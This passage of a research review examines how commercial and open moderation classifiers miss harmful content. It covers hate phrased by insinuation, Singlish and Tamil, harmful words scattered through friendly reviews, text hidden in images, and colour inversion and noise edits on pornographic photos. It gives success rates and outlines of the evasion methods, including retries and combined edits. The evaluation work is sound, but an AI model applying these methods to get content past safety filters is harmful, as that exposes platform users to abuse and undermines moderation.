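All five services missed more implicit than explicit hate, and OpenAI's service and Perspective missed more than half of the implicit hate. Google's service missed the least on ToxiGen, but only by also flagging a large share of the harmless texts. The implicit texts aren't rewordings of the explicit ones, so the table doesn't measure how often rewording evades detection. It does suggest that replacing an open insult with an insinuation has a good chance of getting past most of these services.

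To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers masked words in misclassified texts and recorded how the scores changed. Words such as "lucky" and "health" pushed the scores of hateful texts towards harmless, much as "love" had in 2018. Two of the researchers also read 1,086 missed texts. Implicit hate accounted for 19 to 28% of each service's misses, and 8 to 15% came from unfamiliar or indirect names for the targeted group. Misspelling accounted for at most 3%, although this may only mean that the test sets contain few misspelled texts. In 7 to 12% of cases, the readers thought that the text wasn't hateful and the service had been right.

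The false alarms came instead from words for minority groups. In a separate experiment, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a word for a minority group with its majority counterpart and changed nothing else in the sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the versions with the counterpart. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

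In a similar test, Achara and Chhabra found that OpenAI's flagging rate differed by 13 percentage points between comments about heterosexual people and comments about other orientations. That figure is weaker evidence of bias because one group of comments may have contained more abuse, a problem the swapped sentences avoid.

Dialect causes false alarms too. Among the 928 false alarms that the researchers read, African-American English accounted for up to 7% of a service's total, and slurs that a group has reclaimed accounted for up to 10%. These percentages are shares of the false alarms, so they don't measure how likely a service is to flag a harmless post because of its author's dialect. Measuring that would require a test set of harmless posts in that dialect.

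### Singlish and Tamil

Singlish, the everyday speech of Singapore, mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, often within a sentence, and adds its own slang and abbreviations. A global moderation service may handle each language separately and still misread the mixture, so GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built its own classifier. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared it with six other systems.

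On RabakBench, a public set of Singaporean messages, LionGuard 2 reached an F1 of 88.1 out of 100 in Singlish. The global systems ranged from 55.2 for Llama Guard 3 to 69.6 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, and OpenAI's service scored 64.0. The set also includes translations of the same messages, which makes comparisons between languages fairer. OpenAI's score fell to 7.4 in Tamil, so it probably missed nearly all the harmful messages. Its Tamil scores on two other test sets were 3.8 and 1.3. Google's Model Armor and Llama Guard 4 both scored about 73 in Tamil, higher than their own Singlish scores and LionGuard 2's 66.6 in Tamil.

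The researchers also made five noisy copies of each Singlish message, with random capitals, punctuation and misspellings. OpenAI's F1 score fell from 64.0 to 52.2 and LionGuard 2's fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while the first LionGuard's rose from 58.4 to 64.2. Small spelling changes may therefore still matter when the text is already unfamiliar to the model, though F1 is an imperfect measure of evasion because it also counts false alarms.

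LionGuard 2's advantage seems to come mainly from its training data. With the same design, a version trained only on Singaporean comments averaged 80.3, one trained only on public English datasets averaged 45.3, and one trained on both averaged 81.5. The advantage also seems mostly limited to Singaporean text. On OpenAI's own English test set, LionGuard 2 scored 70.5, while OpenAI's service scored 77.1 and Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2.

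### Text that people piece together by eye

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues scattered the words of a short harmful message through a friendly review of, for example, a hotel or a film, and used layout and formatting to make those words stand out. Readers notice the message, but a text classifier receives the whole review as one long line of words, most of them praise.

The researchers first asked people which versions they could read. In one round, 120 participants compared pairs of versions in 108 formats. In the next, 250 participants typed out any harmful words they found in the 21 best formats. After the researchers checked these answers by hand, recognition averaged 80% and reached 92% for the most readable format.

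They then submitted messages in that format to ten systems, with one attempt per message. The table shows the share of messages each system flagged before and after the change.

| System | Hate | Violence | Sexual content | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 96% → 3% | 93% → 2% | 97% → 3% | 91% → 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 87% → 12% | 82% → 14% | 86% → 17% | 89% → 14% |
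| Amazon Comprehend | 94% → 1% | 95% → 0% | 97% → 3% | 93% → 5% |
| Perspective | 78% → 2% | 71% → 1% | 94% → 6% | 80% → 2% |
| Enkrypt AI | 81% → 0% | 73% → 0% | 97% → 0% | 84% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91% → 0% | 89% → 0% | 89% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 54% → 0% | 54% → 0% | 67% → 0% | 75% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 4% | 95% → 3% | 97% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% → 1% | 89% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
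| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 12% | 98% → 8% | 97% → 8% | 100% → 7% |

Much of the evasion came from the friendly text. Simply mixing the message into a review got about 70% of messages past Perspective, and the full method got 99% past it. A text-only classifier can't detect colour or highlighting, so the remaining gain presumably came from formatting marks in the submitted text or from the position of the words. Lowering the threshold helped only a little and made the classifiers less accurate on other text.

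Four older classifiers, all based on BERT or a close relative, flagged only 60 to 69% of the unaltered messages but still caught 15 to 20% of the disguised ones, more than nearly all the newer systems. The comparison is rough because the two groups were tested on different samples. One plausible explanation is that older models react strongly to single words, even in a hotel review, while models that take more account of context are more likely to treat the whole text as a hotel review. The ability to use context, which helps foundation models with quotation and double meanings, may therefore be a disadvantage here.

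The recognition rates probably overstate the attack's effectiveness, because participants knew they were looking for harmful content and someone scrolling past a review would pay less attention. But participants weren't just guessing, since others who got the same warning and saw only harmless texts reported harm in about 3% of cases.

### Messages about self-harm

Judging by the percentages in the table, only 44 of the messages concerned self-harm. Before the change, GPT-4o missed none of them, Llama Guard 3 missed one, omni-moderation four, Perspective nine and ShieldGemma 11. After it, omni-moderation missed all 44, and Azure's service, the best of the ten, missed 38. One message changes a miss rate by more than two percentage points, so the differences between self-harm and the other categories are too small to rank the categories.

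LionGuard 2 divides self-harm into two levels. The first covers suicidal thoughts and encouragement of self-harm, and the second covers acts or attempts that are under way or imminent. For each text, the classifier gives one probability that the text reaches at least the first level and another that it reaches the second:

0 ≤ P(second level) ≤ P(at least first level) ≤ 1

A service could use the first score to offer help and the second to alert a person at once. Tan and colleagues report F1 scores by level for several systems. Google's Model Armor is missing from the table because it has no self-harm category.

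| System | RabakBench, first level | RabakBench, second level | SimpleSafetyTests, first level | SimpleSafetyTests, second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 58.9 | – | 91.9 | – |
| OpenAI | 61.4 | 51.1 | 91.9 | 66.7 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | – | 65.7 | – | 59.3 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.2 | 24.6 | 63.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 94.7 | 71.4 |

There is no second-level score for LionGuard 2, so its most distinctive feature remains unproven. The other systems weren't built around these levels, so the researchers had to match existing categories to them. For instance, they assigned OpenAI's category for self-harm instructions to the second level, although a message about an attempt contains no instructions.

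SimpleSafetyTests is a small set of harmful English prompts. The reported scores are consistent with 20 self-harm prompts, 10 at each level, of which OpenAI's service flagged 17 and Llama Guard 4 flagged 18. If those counts are right, OpenAI's service missed 15% and Llama Guard 4 missed 10%, and their second-level scores were lower mainly because they flagged both levels alike. Flagging them alike is fine for a filter but doesn't help decide whom to contact first.

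All the systems except Azure's scored lower on RabakBench, which uses Singaporean messages, some of them harmless. The F1 scores don't separate missed messages, which may leave someone without help, from false alarms, which may silence a person offering help.

Neither study used labels from clinicians. Tan and colleagues had their training data labeled by the three language models that agreed best with six human annotators. Yang and colleagues sorted their messages by Llama Guard's categories. A clinician might see danger in an indirect remark that both methods would mark as harmless, so the miss rates for people at real risk could be higher than those reported.

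### Why public test scores look too good

Classifiers can score much higher on familiar data, as Perspective's results on hate speech show. Its developer, Jigsaw, reports an AUC-ROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out test data from Jigsaw. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.83 on ToxiGen, 0.74 on SBIC and 0.70 on HateXplain.

Perspective probably scored high on Civil Comments because the test resembles its training data. Civil Comments might also be an easier test, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's AUC-ROC was 0.87 on Civil Comments, ToxiGen and HateXplain, and 0.81 on SBIC. Amazon's service shows a similar drop to Perspective's, from 0.97 to between 0.73 and 0.79, perhaps because its developers had used the same public comments.

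Guard models face the same problem, since developers often publish a training set and a test set together. Choi and colleagues found that their ExpGuard model was only competitive with existing guard models on eight public benchmarks. It clearly outperformed WildGuard only on their new specialist test, which resembled ExpGuard's training data. WildGuard's results on the public benchmarks had given little indication that it would be weak on the specialist test.

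Tan and colleagues had native speakers write new Tamil test cases, with borderline requests and some deliberately tricky wording. The results allow a comparison within one language.

| System | F1 on three public Tamil test sets | F1 on the new Tamil cases |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 64.5–71.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.8–77.9 | 58.6 |
| Google Model Armor | 63.5–73.4 | 62.9 |

All three systems scored lower on the new cases than on any of the public sets, but only LionGuard 2 scored much lower. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because those for the public sets are calculated with only harmful texts as the target class, while those for the new cases are averaged over harmful and harmless texts.

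The native speakers wrote 391 cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, 309 of them unsafe. The most accurate system, Azure's, judged 72.6% of the cases correctly, less than the 79% that a program would have scored by flagging everything.

Real evaders can also try again after a failure. Yang and colleagues simulated this by allowing up to three attempts per message, each in a different readable format. They report that detection then fell below 1%, although Azure's service had still caught 12 to 17% after a single attempt. A newer benchmark, *EvoHarmBench* (2026), also tests iterative evasion. Tests through a developer's interface leave out the risk that, on a real platform, each failed attempt might draw a moderator's attention or lead to the user losing their account.

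## Text that people can read in a picture and models cannot

A text classifier receives words directly. When the words are part of a picture, a moderation system has to read them before it can classify them, and it can fail at either step. The models in the Hateful Memes study received the text as transcripts, but a service usually gets only the picture.

The service could use a program to extract the text and pass it to a text classifier. This works for an ordinary caption, but if the program finds no text, the classifier has nothing to score. Giving the picture directly to a vision-language model avoids the need for a separate program, but the model still has to recognise the letters.

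### Nine kinds of disguise

In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test, SmuggleBench, to measure both steps. They collected about a million web images that might contain disguised text, used software to group them by similarity, and reduced the groups to nine kinds of disguise.

The first six kinds are hard for a model to read: tiny text, partly covered text, low contrast, handwriting, artistic or distorted lettering, and "AI illusions", which are generated scenes whose overall arrangement forms words. The other three are dense text, text presented as an everyday object such as a receipt, and visual puzzles. Their letters are legible, but the context hides the harmful message.

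The finished set has 1,700 images, 1,100 from the web and 600 that the researchers generated. The generated images are all the low-contrast images and AI illusions. Three annotators checked every image, and the researchers kept only those whose content at least two found legible and unambiguous. As with the messages hidden in friendly reviews, this check doesn't show how many people would notice the text while scrolling.

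Each model had to write down any text in the image and then call the image safe or unsafe. The ASR here is the share of all images that the model called safe. A second measure tracks the reading step:

text extraction rate = images whose harmful text the model transcribed / all images

The table gives the share of images each model passed, then the share it transcribed. A model that passes most images and transcribes few of them is mainly failing to recognize the text, while one that transcribes many and still passes them is failing to classify the text as harmful.

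| Kind of disguise | Images | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny text | 200 | 98.0% / 18.2% | 80.0% / 40.2% |
| Partly covered text | 200 | 98.9% / 9.7% | 82.9% / 22.7% |
| Low contrast | 200 | 99.5% / 4.0% | 96.0% / 5.5% |
| Handwriting | 200 | 95.4% / 15.8% | 60.8% / 44.4% |
| Artistic or distorted lettering | 200 | 100% / 11.1% | 91.0% / 21.1% |
| AI illusions | 400 | 99.5% / 0.3% | 98.8% / 1.8% |
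| Dense text | 100 | 98.0% / 42.3% | 84.0% / 62.6% |
| Everyday objects | 100 | 99.0% / 58.0% | 87.0% / 72.0% |
| Visual puzzles | 100 | 99.0% / 35.0% | 80.0% / 58.0% |
| Average of the nine kinds | | 98.6% / 21.6% | 84.5% / 36.5% |

The averages weight each kind of image equally, although there are four times as many AI illusions as visual puzzles. Weighting every image equally instead lowers the transcription rate to about 15% for GPT-5 and 28% for Gemini, and changes the pass rates by less than two percentage points.

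Larger models did hardly any better. Among four sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the smallest let through 91.9% of the images and the largest, with almost 30 times as many parameters, let through 90.4%.

### Reading failures and judgement failures

The two rates together set a lower limit on how often a model read the text and passed the image anyway:

images read but passed ≥ images transcribed + images passed − 100%

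In the second group, Gemini transcribed the harmful text in 64.2% of the images and passed 83.7% of all the images. It must therefore have transcribed and still passed at least 47.9% of the images, or about three quarters of those it transcribed.

Li and colleagues attribute the high pass rates in the first group to the models failing to read the text. This explanation fits Gemini better than GPT-5. GPT-5 transcribed the text in 9.9% of the group's images but flagged only 1.5% of the group, so it passed at least 85% of the images it had read. Better reading alone would therefore not have made it a good moderator on this test.

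One possible reason is that GPT-5 read the messages but classified them as harmless. Its instructions covered hate speech, pornography, violence and "malicious redirection", which means luring people to another site or account. Even a model that reads a contact name perfectly may classify it as harmless when it appears without context. The researchers report results by kind of disguise, not by type of harm, so the figures don't show whether GPT-5 missed threats as often as advertisements.

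The transcription measure can also overstate how often models find the harmful message, because it counts a text as read if every character of the message appears somewhere in the model's answer, in any order. An acrostic poem, for example, hides its message in the first letters of its lines, so a model that copies out the poem is counted as having read the message even if it did not detect it. Some of the apparent failures of judgement in the second group may therefore be failures to find the message.

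The collection includes these images because they disguise text, so the 98.6% pass rate doesn't apply to ordinary posts. It has no undisguised versions for comparison, so the rate includes messages the model would have passed in plain type.

### Causes and countermeasures

Li and colleagues name three reasons models miss this text. The vision encoder, the part of the model that processes the image, captures fine texture better than large shapes, so it picks up the trees in a forest but misses the word they form. Models have also learned to read mostly from clean text. And their training data contain few examples of disguised harmful messages, so they don't connect the disguise with bad intent. All three are plausible, but the researchers did little to establish how much each contributes, and they acknowledge that they did not extensively compare different vision encoders.

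They tried two countermeasures. First, they gave the largest Qwen3-VL a longer instruction to describe the image, transcribe all its text and look for hidden meanings before deciding whether to flag it. Second, they fine-tuned an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on half of the SmuggleBench images and an equal number of harmless ones, then tested it on the other half of SmuggleBench. The last column shows how often each model flagged harmless web images.

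| | Disguised images passed | Text transcribed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B, ordinary instruction | 90.4% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, step-by-step instruction | 83.2% | 32.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, before fine-tuning | 95.0% | 24.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, after fine-tuning | 13.5% | 34.9% | 8.2% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most with visual puzzles, where the share of images the model let through fell from 91% to 76%. It made no difference to AI illusions, where the model still let through 99%, because reasoning about text can't help if the model hasn't detected it.

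As the first two columns show, the fine-tuned model flagged 86.5% of the disguised images but transcribed only 34.9%, so it must have flagged at least half of them without reading the message correctly. Li and colleagues infer that it had mostly learned what disguised images look like. A flag on that basis might be enough to send an image to a human moderator, but it is a poor reason to remove the image.

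Models may also make more mistakes on harmless images than the last column suggests, because the researchers used ordinary web pictures that they had not chosen to resemble the disguised text. A model that reacts to the style of lettering might do much worse on handwritten birthday cards or decorative shop signs.

### The same words in plain view

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared plain and hidden versions of 23 slurs and 39 pictures of hate symbols, which shows how much the disguise contributes to evasion. The researchers generated 1,860 scenes with a slur or symbol hidden in each, and annotators could make out the message in 1,571 of them. The table shows the share of images each system flagged.

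| System | Slurs, plain | Slurs, hidden | Symbols, plain | Symbols, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 1.0% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft, image service | 0% | 0% | 12.8% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
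| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |

GPT-4o recognised every plain slur and almost none of the hidden ones, so the disguise caused nearly all of its misses. OpenAI's commercial moderation service flagged one of the 23 plain slurs, and two other commercial services flagged none, so a hateful word in a picture may not need a disguise to get past these services. OpenAI's and Google's rates are low because neither service has a hate category for images.

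Annotators noticed 1,031 of the hidden messages at once but found the other 540 only after the researchers blurred or shrank the picture. GPT-4o flagged only 5.3% of the slurs that annotators had noticed at once. When the researchers blurred the pictures and increased the contrast, its overall rate rose from about 3% to 70%. It could usually judge the message once the distracting detail was gone, which suggests that it had missed the messages because it couldn't read them.

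*SMSP* (2026) reports a similar comparison in which the models only had to recognise characters, without making any judgement. People were almost always right. The accuracy of all six models, from the Qwen, GLM, GPT, Gemini and Claude families, fell by more than 65% when the characters were hidden in a scene or in visual noise. Larger hidden characters were harder for the models to recognise than smaller ones.

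### Newer models

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025. Li and colleagues also tested a wider range of models on about a tenth of SmuggleBench. Claude Opus 4.5 let through 82.4% of the images in this smaller set, Gemini 3 Pro 83.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.7%. Judging by the percentages, the set had only seven images for one kind of disguise, so these differences mean little. The four versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before they answer all let through more images than the ordinary versions, with 93.8% against 88.9% for the largest model.

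Two later studies test newer models, but only on whether they can read the text. In *ArmorOCR*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about hard-to-read text in 383 images collected from real sources. Gemini 3 Flash answered 45.2% correctly, GLM 5.3 Flash 35.2%, Kimi K3 35.0% and GPT-5.1 26.5%.

Results varied widely by type of text. Gemini 3 Flash answered 74.3% of the questions about low-contrast text but 17.1% of those about words blended into a generated scene. On the small SmuggleBench set, the same model transcribed 6.3% of the low-contrast images. The two studies' low-contrast categories differ greatly in difficulty, perhaps because SmuggleBench's images were generated and the other study's were real. A benchmark's category names are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a service's own traffic.

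Cao and colleagues also trained a model to read difficult text. It answered 57.1% of their questions, the best result in the comparison, but transcribed only 17.1% of the images in SmuggleBench's first group. The model it was based on transcribed 13.3%.

The most recent evidence comes from images that people had actually posted. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. Each contains text that people can read by squinting or stepping back. The researchers scored the transcriptions by average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which gives partial credit for small mistakes:

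score for one text = 1 − (character edits needed to correct it / length of the longer version), or 0 if the edits amount to half the length or more

The final result is the average score multiplied by 100. Six people scored 98.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, 8.3. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored higher than all three, at 26.5. Almost all the images mix Chinese and Latin characters, which may have helped the Qwen model. On the Latin letters alone, it scored the same as Claude.

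These results show that newer general-purpose models have not solved the problem, but they don't show how common it is. Images that a moderation model had reported as containing no text prompted the study, so the collection probably over-represents images that models find hard. The text is mostly web addresses, contact details and slogans. A reading score alone doesn't show whether a model would have flagged the image, and GPT-5's results on SmuggleBench suggest that it might read an advertisement and still not flag it.

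Peng and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the small Qwen model. A simple classifier trained on the output of its vision encoder could tell generated scenes with hidden text from matching scenes without it, with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.98. It was much worse at telling which character was present, at 0.72 for Chinese and 0.61 for Latin letters, so the encoder's output seems to contain little information about what the text is. A moderation system might still be able to use that output to detect hidden text and send the picture to a person.

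Filtering out fine detail raised the model's score on the real images, but increasing the contrast did not. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation that texture obscures the larger shapes. After special training, the same model scored 88.6 on the original images, which shows that they contain enough information for a model to read them. The training also made the model somewhat worse at reading ordinary documents.

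Researchers disagree about how much shrinking a picture helps models read it. *SemVink* (2025) reports that models recognised at most 5.4% of hidden words and objects at full size, but more than 90% in small versions. When Peng and colleagues tried newer models on the hidden-text images from that study, the best ready-made model read 33.9% of them after shrinking, and two people allowed to squint read 35.7% on average. The studies used different sizes and models, but those differences don't seem enough to explain so large a gap. On the real profile photos, shrinking raised Gemini's score from 18.2 to 44.9 but lowered Claude's from 22.3 to 11.1.

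### Pictures combined with sound and text

Videos add a soundtrack and often a written description, and either can mislead a model about what it sees. *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* (Mustakim, Islam and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,009 short YouTube videos, 55% of them inappropriate by the researchers' definition. The researchers left the videos unchanged but gave the models false accounts of the picture, the sound and the overall meaning, which made harmful videos seem innocent and innocent ones harmful. With all three accounts together, the ten models misjudged between 77% and 95% of the videos. GPT-4o mini misjudged 91%, up from 80 to 84% with only one account. These rates include innocent videos that a model flagged; for harmful videos alone, the range was 59 to 98%. The researchers don't report error rates without the false accounts, so it is unknown how many of the errors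 those accounts caused. The models also saw only five frames of each video and made their final decision from their own written explanation, without the video. The result is a reason not to let an uploader's description influence the verdict, but it is weak evidence about how well models moderate the videos themselves.

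## Simple image edits against three commercial services

Pictures with hidden messages are designed to be hard for a machine to read, but someone who wants to get an ordinary pornographic or violent photograph past a filter has to alter it. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied altered pornographic images that criminals were already using for illicit advertising. The alterations included noise, changed colours, unusual shapes and transparent boxes over the picture. Viewers could easily see the alterations and still tell what the picture showed.

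In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published an audit of how well OpenAI's omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google SafeSearch withstand ordinary image edits. They tested seven edits and sent the services about 600,000 queries.

### Why the audit used ordinary edits

Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to test large companies' services with a substitute model, but did not know how to build one that matched the target. This problem prompted *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023), which compared seven mathematical attacks with six simple edits on harmless tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The mathematical attacks were weaker when the substitute matched the target poorly. The simple edits worked well, and they need no substitute.

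Earlier researchers had also used simple edits against commercial services, mostly to change the labels of everyday objects. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, added more and more black and white dots to 100 photographs until Google's service returned completely different labels for every one. SafeSearch is part of the same product.

Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, tested noise, rotation and colour changes on 100 cat photographs. With noise added, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai mislabelled nearly all of the photographs, while Amazon still labelled more than half correctly. Microsoft had recognised only 58 of the unedited cats, and the paper counted every wrong label as a success for the edit, so Microsoft's result includes many photographs it would have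 mislabelled anyway.

The 2026 audit applied seven edits to moderation services:

| Edit | What it does to the picture | Adjustable strength |
|---|---|---|
| Box blur | Replaces each pixel with the average of the square around it | Yes |
| Gaussian blur | Does the same but gives nearby pixels more weight | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random amount to the pixel values | Yes |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns randomly chosen pixels black or white | Yes |
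| Greyscale | Removes the colour | No |
| Colour inversion | Makes a negative | No |
| Channel swap | Exchanges the red, green and blue values | No |

Alecci and colleagues chose commercial services because small developers can add them easily. Open models such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 need suitable hardware, and the researchers left them for later work. They focused particularly on OpenAI's service because it is free and so attractive to companies without their own moderation system.

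### How the similarity limit works

Blur and noise settings use different scales, such as a blur radius and a share of blackened pixels, so Alecci and colleagues used the similarity measure MS-SSIM to set a common limit on how much the edits could damage the image.

Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik (2003), in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, designed MS-SSIM to predict how people would rate the quality of a damaged image. A program compares small patches at the same position in the two images. For each pair of patches, x and y, it calculates:

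contrast = (2σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> + C₂) / (σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² + C₂)

structure = (σ<sub>xy</sub> + C₃) / (σ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> + C₃)

Here σ<sub>x</sub> and σ<sub>y</sub> measure how much the pixels vary within each patch, and the covariance σ<sub>xy</sub> shows whether the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants C₂ and C₃ keep the result stable when a patch is almost uniform.

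The program then halves the resolution of both images and repeats the comparison, until it has results at five scales. At the coarsest scale, it also compares average brightness. It combines the results as follows, with scale 1 the finest:

MS-SSIM = brightness<sub>5</sub><sup>0.1333</sup> × S₁<sup>0.0448</sup> × S₂<sup>0.2856</sup> × S₃<sup>0.3001</sup> × S₄<sup>0.2363</sup> × S₅<sup>0.1333</sup>

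S is contrast multiplied by structure at each scale. The exponents are weights, which Wang and colleagues derived by having eight people, including one of the authors, pick out images that seemed equally good despite being damaged at different scales. Damage to the finest details mattered least to them, so S₁ has the smallest exponent. If S₁ fell to 0.1 and everything else stayed perfect, MS-SSIM would still be 0.90, compared with 0.50 if S₃ fell to 0.1 instead.

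The limit therefore allows a lot of fine-grained damage, such as scattered black and white dots, which may help an evader. Li and colleagues suggested in their work on hidden text that vision models register fine texture better than large shapes. If that also applies to these commercial services, noise could disturb the classifier far more than it lowers the similarity score.

Wang and colleagues checked the measure against human ratings of 344 compressed images and found a correlation of 0.97. But those images had only compression damage, not added noise or changed colours. The scores in their plot also start at 0.7, while Alecci and colleagues quote noise results for a minimum score of 0.6. The human ratings are therefore weak evidence of how people would see the noisiest images in the audit.

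Quality ratings also don't directly measure whether people can recognise an image. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) notes that MS-SSIM doesn't directly test whether an image's meaning survives. Other research makes it plausible that people could still recognise most of the edited pictures. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) found that people were more robust than the neural networks of the time to nearly all of 12 kinds of image damage. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) reports the same for blur and noise. Neither study tested the images in the audit, and Alecci and colleagues did not ask people to judge them.

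The three colour edits had no similarity limit, and MS-SSIM would have been a poor measure of similarity for them anyway. In a negative, light and dark areas swap, so the covariance with the original becomes negative and the structure value is close to −1, although most people can still tell what the picture shows. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), which examines the single-scale version, warns that raising a negative value to a fractional power, as MS-SSIM does, gives an undefined result.

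Greyscale has the opposite problem because programs often convert both images to greyscale before comparing them, and a greyscale copy would then score as almost identical to the original. *Understanding SSIM* gives examples of visibly different colours that score about 0.99.

### Pornographic images at all three services

Alecci and colleagues compared the three services only on pornography, because all three cover it and testing every service on every collection would have cost too much. They drew a random sample from LSPD, a research collection of more than 500,000 pornographic and other images. They calculated that 665 images would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99% confidence, and rounded up to 1,000.

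The table gives the share of flagged images that passed after each edit, with the number of images, calculated from the percentages, in brackets.

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before editing | 962 | 985 | 912 |
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Channel swap | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
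| Salt-and-pepper noise, similarity at least 0.6 | 45.53% (438) | 31.68% (312) | 30.37% (277) |

Amazon's result for inversion stands out. Any Rekognition label counted as a catch, which should have kept Amazon's rate low, yet 423 negatives passed.

Greyscale removes the colours and the channel swap makes them unnatural, but neither got many images past Amazon's Rekognition. Inversion also swaps light and dark areas, so Rekognition probably depends heavily on the normal pattern of light and shade. Amazon's service was the most robust of the four in Goodman and Wei's test, but that test used a different task and an older model, so the two results don't show that the service has become weaker.

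Google and OpenAI are much closer to each other. The differences in their attack success rates (ASRs) could be due to chance, both for inversion (6.29% for Google and 8.11% for OpenAI) and for noise (31.68% and 30.37%). OpenAI's ASR for noise is slightly lower, but Google still flagged more of the noisy images because it had missed fewer before editing. If the images that passed unedited also passed with noise, Google caught 673 of the 1,000, OpenAI 635 and Amazon 524.

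These figures don't show which service is best overall, because the comparison included no harmless images. A service that flagged every picture would have an ASR of 0%. Google's service may have caught more pornography partly because it flags more readily, and the audit didn't test how many harmless beach photographs or medical pictures it would flag. The researchers also don't list the SafeSearch categories they considered. Including "racy", for instance, would make it harder for an image to pass.

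Someone who tried both edits could get more images through than the table shows. If they submitted an inverted copy and a noisy copy of each image, at least one copy would get through for 46% to 90% of the images Amazon had flagged, depending on how often both edits work on the same image. The range would be 32% to 38% for Google and 30% to 38% for OpenAI.

The noise results also count only the strongest version of each image within the similarity limit. A classifier might flag that version but pass a weaker one, so a person who tried several strengths would succeed at a rate at least as high as the published one.

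### A wider test of OpenAI's model

Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's model on UnsafeBench and Hateful Memes. They limited this test to OpenAI because it required many queries and OpenAI's service was free.

| | LSPD | UnsafeBench, three categories | Hateful Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 3,010 | 11,605 |
| Flagged before editing | 912 | 704 | 1,337 |
| Greyscale | 4.17% (38) | 16.34% (115) | 13.61% (182) |
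| Channel swap | 1.32% (12) | 16.90% (119) | 14.14% (189) |
| Colour inversion | 8.11% (74) | 34.66% (244) | 21.47% (287) |

The 34.66% for UnsafeBench is the share of initially flagged images that passed as negatives after the edit, or 244 of 704. Those 244 images are 8% of the full collection of 3,010. Another 2,306 images had passed without any editing.

By Qu and colleagues' labels, 1,274 of the images in these three categories are unsafe, so the model's 704 flags give a recall of at most 55%. If 100 of the flagged images were harmless, the model would have caught 604 of the unsafe ones, or 47%. The 704 flags are 23.4% of all the images in these categories, but that share is not the recall, because most of the images were labelled safe. (Qu and colleagues count 3,008 images in the three categories, two fewer than the audit.)

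After inversion, 460 of the original flags remained. Even if all of these were correct, they would cover only 36% of the images labelled unsafe. After inversion, the model may also have flagged some images it had missed before, but the audit doesn't report whether it did.

The rates on UnsafeBench are much higher than those on LSPD, and chance can't explain the gap. For inversion, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points on UnsafeBench and 1.8 on LSPD. The most likely reason for the gap is that LSPD is mainly similar, explicit pornography, which OpenAI's model presumably scores far above its threshold. UnsafeBench includes milder and more ambiguous pictures, many of which probably score just above the threshold. An edit that lowers every score by the same amount would then remove far more flags from UnsafeBench.

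Greyscale and the channel swap change a picture in quite different ways, yet they removed almost the same share of flags, 16.3% and 16.9% on UnsafeBench and 13.6% and 14.1% on Hateful Memes. This is some evidence that both edits may be removing flags from the same borderline images, which almost any change would push below the threshold.

OpenAI's service returns a score for every image, so an evaluator could check this by comparing the scores before and after each edit. The evaluator could also re-save each flagged image without visible changes and resubmit it. If some of these copies were no longer flagged, the colour edits would explain less of the evasion. Alecci and colleagues report neither comparison.

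### What the flagged memes can show

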